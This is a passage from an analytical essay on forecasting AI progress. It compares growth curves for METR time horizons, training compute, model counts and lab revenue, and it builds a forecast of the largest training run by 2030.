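The choice of models affects the estimate here too. The public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading, and that including the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The break date has a larger effect. An April 2026 analysis that put the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, gave an acceleration of 4.3x, because the period after the break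 was so short that it contained little more than the jump.

METR's comparison period began in March 2024, around the time of the earlier acceleration. If Epoch AI's 90 percent speed-up is right and applies equally to Anthropic's version of the index, Anthropic's models are now improving about 3.6 times as fast as the frontier did before April 2024. A forecaster needs to know whether a claim of doubled progress is relative to the rate before or after that acceleration.

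### When the same work gives two growth rates

*TasteVal* clearly shows how much the measure matters. P-Zero Research tested the same models on the same eight research problems and scored the results in two ways. The first score is how much less computing time a model needs than a human expert to reach the same result. It doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. The second score is how good the final result is, regardless of computing time, and it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

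This resembles the 88 percent row for ImageNet. Results improve slowly late in a research project, so a model that does slightly better overall can match the expert's final result much earlier. The three-month rate may still be the right one for a forecaster who wants to know how much more AI can get out of a fixed amount of computing time. When P-Zero Research put that rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

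Data from real work show a similar split. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two points for each month gives a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

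Two points per curve are weak evidence, especially for the 80 percent figures, which lie far outside the measured range. But they help explain why Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that real-world horizons at the 80 percent level have fallen well behind forecasts. METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent on its own tasks, which are tidier than real work. Someone forecasting how much work AI can do with little checking would want to use the 80 percent horizon, which for now appears to be growing more slowly.

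### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Its timelines model gave substantial weight to a curve that rises faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model.

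The curve has a striking property. If the first doubling takes D months, all later doublings together fit into a finite time:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 50 minutes or three seconds. titotal objected to a model in which AI's present abilities matter so little, and argued that neither the shape of the curve nor the 10 percent came from the data. In its March 2025 paper, METR had also found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one.

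The forecasters replied that time horizons can't keep growing at a merely exponential rate forever. An AI that can do any task a human can, however long, has no finite time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards before that point. They also expected later doublings to be easier, because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. The faster growth since 2024 seemed to support them. They accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but still considered faster-than-exponential growth a serious possibility.

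The next table extends four curves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The curves are simpler than the AI 2027 model, which also included other factors.

| First doubling | Later doublings | One month of work | Ten years of work | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | same length | August 2029 | August 2033 | never |
| 7 months | 10 percent shorter each time | May 2028 | September 2029 | December 2030 |
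| 4.5 months | same length | January 2028 | August 2030 | never |
| 4.5 months | 10 percent shorter each time | March 2027 | February 2028 | November 2028 |

Past data do little to separate the top and bottom rows. The steady seven-month curve, traced backwards, reaches a four-minute horizon in January 2023, and the accelerating 4.5-month curve reaches it in May 2023. GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon, came out between those dates, in March 2023. But the two curves reach a horizon of ten years of work more than five years apart.

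Newer data count against the slowest curve, which predicts a horizon of 2.6 hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's interval for that model is 5 to 66 hours. But the newer data can't show whether growth is steady or accelerating. For the same date, the steady 4.5-month curve predicts 4.8 hours and the accelerating curve predicts 5.7 hours. That difference of less than 20 percent is too small to detect when the upper end of METR's interval is 13 times the lower end.

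## How should a forecaster choose, and how wrong should the forecast be expected to be?

Several curves often fit the past data but diverge within a few years. The record of earlier forecasts helps show which choices have worked and how large the errors tend to be.

### How well past rates predicted the largest training runs

The largest known training run is now OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates it at almost 10²⁷ FLOP, over 50 million times as much as GPT-1. This is consistent with Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips running at 40 percent of a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second,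 the total would be 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Infobae estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. That is close to the billion-dollar run Cottier and colleagues expected by the start of 2027, although Infobae's estimate uses hourly chip prices and their forecast used amortised costs.

Astra also allows a longer test of extrapolation from GPT-3. This one is a true retrodiction, meaning it forecasts a known outcome using only earlier data. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). The table projects forward from GPT-3 at both rates and at their geometric mean, 4.7x.

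| Date and model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 3.2x a year | At 4.7x a year | At 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| December 2023, Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| July 2025, Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | about 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁸ |

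The frontier sample gave the worst forecast of the largest runs, even though it would have looked like the obvious choice in 2020 and its interval was narrower on a logarithmic scale than the one for notable models. Growth at the frontier had already slowed around 2018, but a straight line through the whole decade hid this. From GPT-3 to Astra, compute grew 3.6x a year, which is within the interval for notable models and far below the one for frontier models. The middle rate was the most accurate until 2025, but its forecast for Astra is five times Astra's compute.

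Epoch AI's 2024 recommendation of 4x to 5x growth a year came close to Grok 4's compute when extended from Gemini Ultra, but it overestimates Astra's. For September 2026 it gives 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two to four times Astra's compute, because growth from Gemini Ultra to Astra was only 3.0x a year. An undisclosed run could have used more compute than Astra's, which would make the forecast more accurate than it appears here.

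GPT-5 shows what a forecaster can gain by looking beyond the trend line. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT generations had each grown by roughly two orders of magnitude, which implied about 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5, but it took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much capacity every year, which You considered unrealistic. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to take more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, and its total compute was nearly five times GPT-4.5's.

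### Forecasts of model counts and revenue

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) made a similar forecast of 24 models by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 12 to 38.

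Both forecasts now look too high. Public estimates put Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would add a fifth model. Anthropic released many models in 2026, but most took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as IT之家 reports. Google, OpenAI and others may have several more above 10²⁶ FLOP that outsiders can't count. But reaching 30 would take about 25 of these uncounted models, and even reaching 10 is uncertain.

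The two forecasts provide little independent support for each other, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's data. A backtest did not reveal the problem either. When Epoch AI fitted its method to data up to 2022 and predicted model counts for 2024, it missed by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

One likely reason for the larger error is that the forecast depends on how many developers stay close to the record. Epoch AI found this to be the most important input in the early years. The record kept pace until mid-2025, but a single company, xAI, held it. A forecaster could have predicted Grok 4's compute well and still been wrong about how many other models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

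The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI treats a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together count as one. A regulator that counted each released version would get a higher number.

Epoch AI's forecast from early 2026 turned out much better. Since each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic had grown 10x a year and OpenAI 3.4x, so Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if both trends continued. Epoch AI called this method aggressive because such fast growth usually slows, and both companies expected theirs to. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025. If OpenAI's revenue was then about 1.7 times Anthropic's, using the 7x rate would have delayed the projected crossover by about three months.

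Anthropic very probably did overtake OpenAI around then. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Nathan Benaich's annual report, puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in late summer. Anthropic had roughly $9 billion of the $30 billion, which leaves $21 billion for OpenAI. To account for half of the $105 billion, OpenAI would have had to grow at a rate of 4x a year, faster than its trend. Anthropic's revenue was already approaching $45 billion by early May.

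The forecast was right about the crossover but far too low on Anthropic's revenue. Growth of 10x a year from $14 billion in early 2026 would have brought revenue to about $25 billion three months later. Both the 7x rate and the companies' own caution made the forecast worse. A shorter window captured a slowdown that lasted only months.

### How quickly errors grow

A handful of AI forecasts can't show how large errors usually are, but researchers have tested simple extrapolation on many other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used cost data for 53 technologies. For many past dates, they made a forecast using the rate of improvement over the previous few years, then compared it with what followed.

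Their model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of cost changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. A bad year does not pull the technology back to an old trend line afterwards. In the simplest version, the typical error is

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Under the root, the τ term comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. With five yearly changes, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty.

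The actual forecast errors for the 53 technologies were somewhat larger than the formula predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Once corrected for this, the formula described the errors well across technologies and horizons. The accuracy of extrapolation can therefore be measured, and its errors grow faster than the standard interval around a fitted line suggests, because that interval is calculated as if every deviation from the line were temporary.

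There is little data for applying the formula to AI. The compute of the largest known run grew about 6.5x in 2021, 1.3x in 2022, 19x in 2023, not at all in 2024, 10x in 2025 and 2x in 2026. The average is 3.8x a year, and the yearly shocks are typically 0.52 orders of magnitude. For a forecast four years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 22.

But the large and small years alternate. A developer builds a giant cluster, sets a record and then needs time to build the next, so part of each shock disappears within a year. Repeating the calculation with three two-year steps, over which the record grew about 8x, 19x and 20x, gives a typical error of only a factor of 2.4. Three steps are too few to make that figure reliable either. The typical error probably lies between the two estimates.

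Forecasting competitions have tested other ways to extend a trend. In *The M4 Competition* (2020), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. A standard method that continues the latest trend unchanged had an average error of 13.8 percent. Assuming no change apart from seasonal variation gave 13.6 percent. A damped trend, in which growth fades over time, gave 12.7 percent.

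A damped forecast multiplies each year's growth on the logarithmic scale by a number φ below one:

growth over h years = g × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here g is the current growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. If compute is currently growing 4.2x a year and φ is 0.9, the damped forecast is 85-fold growth over four years, compared with 311-fold without damping. Damping would have improved recent compute forecasts. A forecast that starts from Gemini Ultra, with growth of 5x a year and the same φ, gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025 and 1.9 × 10²⁷ for September 2026. These figures are closer to Grok 4 and Astra than the undamped forecasts are. Damping would have worsened the forecast of Anthropic's revenue, which was already too low.

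The evidence for combining forecasts is stronger. In the M4 competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. In *Combining Forecasts* (2001), Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons and found that a plain average had errors 12.5 percent lower than the typical individual forecast in it, with reductions ranging from 3 to 24 percent. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, as they did when the 3.2x and 6.9x rates were projected from GPT-3. It helps less when all the forecasts share an error, which is likely when they use the same database.

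### Extrapolating without an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2009 talk, *A New Way to Explain Explanation*, that a forecast of a continuing trend is worthless without a specific account of what causes it. Anthropic's revenue data, for example, don't show when its growth rate would become impossible to sustain. Its revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in spring 2026. The same growth for another three years would bring it to $9 trillion, and three years after that to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times the current world economy.

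A method that fails over six years can still be useful over one. Extrapolating the revenue trend correctly predicted that the leader would change earlier than either company's own expectations implied, and extrapolating the compute trend predicted Grok 4. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used no causal information but were still accurate enough to be useful. Although Deutsch's argument is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, the record does not support ignoring short ones.

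Scott Alexander, by contrast, argues that forecasters should not expect a trend to bend soon just because it must bend eventually. His *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists cases where forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and the *World Energy Outlook* did the same for solar installations. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a flattening, but the next model released did not fit that prediction.

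For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is

a / (a + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. It then has an even chance of lasting seven more years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two years.

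To use the formula, a forecaster has to decide when the trend began, which is again a choice of window. The chance that growth in frontier compute will keep its pace from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 is 81 percent if the trend began in 2010, but 69 percent if it began with the slowdown of 2018. For capabilities, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the latest change of pace to April 2024, which gives a 40 percent chance over the same period.

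Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster arrives at a random point in the trend's life. People tend to publish a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months was under six years old when the company published it in 2018. The formula gave it a 26 percent chance of ending within two years, and by most accounts it had already ended. One case does not refute the rule, since events with a 26 percent chance happen often. A forecaster can use the rule to set the probability of a break, but not the growth rate after it.

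### Modelling the causes

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can ask what happens if the driver changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute, everything depends on how fast that total grows:

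growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β measures how strongly extra experiments improve the algorithms in the long run. With γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, the multiplier is roughly 0.9. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

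To check the assumption that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training data. Most of those time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the largest models showed signs of diminishing returns.

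They then used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent time horizon of one month seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. With diminishing returns included, the delay for even a one-week horizon at 50 percent grows from two years to seven.

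OpenAI has since made larger plans, and the model can include them. If spending grows 1.65x a year and operations per dollar improve by the usual 1.4x, compute grows 2.3x a year. The time horizon would then double about every 11 months.

Newer data raise doubts about the model because they show that the relation between compute and time horizons has not stayed constant. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, the formula gives growth in time horizons of 3.4x a year, close to the long trend of 3.6x. But METR's data since 2023 show growth of about 7x a year.

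The model also excludes AI systems doing research as a possible cause of the acceleration. In the model, compute, not research labour, limits progress on algorithms, so AI research cannot speed it up. But thezvi reports that METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which human research labour matters too, though better AI still does not add to that labour. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50.

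The causal model is still the best of these approaches for estimating how much a slowdown in compute would matter if nothing else changed, which a straight-line extrapolation cannot do. But it can be wrong about the causes, and its precise dates make this easy to forget, so it works best as one forecast among several.

### The largest training run at the end of 2030

The evidence supports a short procedure for a forecast of this kind:

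1. Fix the question and the unit before looking at growth rates.
2. Calculate the forecast for every reasonable combination of sample, window and curve, and report them all.
3. Test the method on years that played no part in the fit.
4. Check whether the result needs more chips or money than anyone is likely to have.
5. Widen the interval for the chance that the trend breaks.

The question here is how many FLOP the largest publicly known training run will have used by 31 December 2030, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning but not failed attempts. These details matter because related quantities grow at very different rates. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 4.6x a year in inference capacity and 2.6x a year in peak operations. If those rates continued, the ratio of inference capacity to peak operations would be 13 times as large at the end of 2030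 as in mid-2026.

Statisticians call the second step specification curve analysis. In a 2020 paper of that name, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson propose that researchers list every defensible way to analyse a dataset, run them all and show the results in order of size. They applied this to a famous claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Only a small minority of the 1,728 reasonable analyses gave a statistically significant result.

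For training compute, the table uses nine growth rates and two starting points, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Two of the rates come from end points and the rest from fitted lines.

| Sample and window | Growth a year | From Grok 4 (FLOP) | From GPT-6 Astra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra | 3.0x | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Frontier models after a kink in 2018, with AlphaGo | 3.3x | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
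| Largest run at each year's end, 2020 to 2026 | 3.8x | 7.7 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 4.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Frontier models after a kink in 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.2x | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Notable models since 2010, newer data | 4.7x | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Frontier models after a jump in 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.8x | 2.8 × 10³⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁹ |
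| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.0x | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The 18 forecasts differ by up to a factor of 44. Updating the starting point from Grok 4 to Astra lowers every forecast by a factor of two to four, because compute only doubled in the 14 months between the two models. A forecaster who accepts the estimate for Astra has no good reason to start from Grok 4. The forecasts that start from Astra range from 1.1 × 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a median of 4.8 × 10²⁹.

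The grid's forecasts depend on which growth rates are included. Growth of 9.5x a year, the rate for notable language models since 2017, would give 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, but that rate measures how language models caught up with the frontier, not growth at the frontier itself. Eight of the nine rates in the grid come from versions of the same database, so they overlap heavily and the median does not summarize nine independent forecasts.

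The retrodiction from GPT-3 and the forecast from Gemini Ultra test the rates against later years. In both, rates of 5x and above overshot Astra by a factor of four or more. This is a reason to give more weight to the lower half of the table, though a single large run in 2027 could reverse this conclusion.

Chip supply is the next check. The world had about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, as quarterly sales have recently, it will reach 1.3 billion by mid-2030, when a run ending that December might start. The table shows what one developer could do with them, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

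| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the world's chips | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| Portion used for the run | 15 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Length of the run | 4 months | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| Utilisation | 40 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

The middle case is somewhat below the median of the grid. It would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the stock grew only 2x a year. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would roughly double every figure in the last row.

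Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios are a useful starting point for forecasting spending. They put the cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 at $30 billion if progress disappoints, $200 billion if trends continue and $1 trillion if investors expect widespread automation. Epoch AI first used $300 billion and $2 trillion for the two higher scenarios, but lowered these figures after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need.

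These budgets convert into compute as follows:

1. In mid-2023, an H100 with its share of servers and networking cost about $36,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range.
2. Epoch AI expects performance per dollar to improve 1.3x a year, or 6.3-fold by mid-2030.
3. A $200 billion cluster would therefore equal about 35 million H100s.
4. In half a year at 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

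The $30 billion cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time, and the $1 trillion cluster about 10³⁰. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has improved by an average of 1.49x a year since 2023. If that continued, all three figures would be about 2.6 times higher.

Renting the $200 billion cluster for half a year might cost $50 billion, if rents stay at their present ratio to purchase prices. That is about 14 percent of the roughly $370 billion that OpenAI's plans imply it will spend on computing in 2030. GPT-4.5's final training run took roughly 6 percent of the company's compute spending in 2024. A run of this size therefore looks affordable, but only for a company that gives it a larger share of its compute budget than OpenAI gave GPT-4.5's.

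The estimates based on trend, chips and money are thus about 5 × 10²⁹, 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their geometric mean, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is the central forecast if the current pace roughly holds. Reaching it requires growth of 3.8x a year from Astra.

Lindy's law gives a 31 percent chance that the trend since 2018 will break by the end of 2030. If growth continued at 3.8x a year until the end of 2027 and then slowed to 2x a year, the largest run would take about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If spending stopped rising then and only better chips added compute, the largest run would take 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

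A forecaster can combine the two possibilities into one forecast. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that growth continues, with a central value of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a typical error of a factor of three. In the other 30 percent of cases, the central value is 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the typical error is a factor of five. The median is then about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the 90 percent interval runs from about 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

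These probabilities and errors are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Raising the typical error in the first case to a factor of four barely changes the interval. The interval depends much more on the chance and depth of a break, which set its lower end. Chips and money limit the upper end more than any growth rate does.

The interval spans a factor of about 200. The published 90 percent interval for frontier growth from 2010 to 2024 is 4.9x to 5.7x a year. Extending that growth from Astra would give 0.9 to 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which spans only a factor of two.

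The next large training run will narrow the range. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to train Astra's successor on 400,000 chips, according to Infobae, but he gave no date. With similar chips and training time, that run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model comes out by September 2027, the largest run will have grown 4x in a year, slightly faster than in the central forecast. If it takes until September 2028 and no other developer trains a larger model first, growth will have been 2x a year. At that pace, the largest run would reach only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030.
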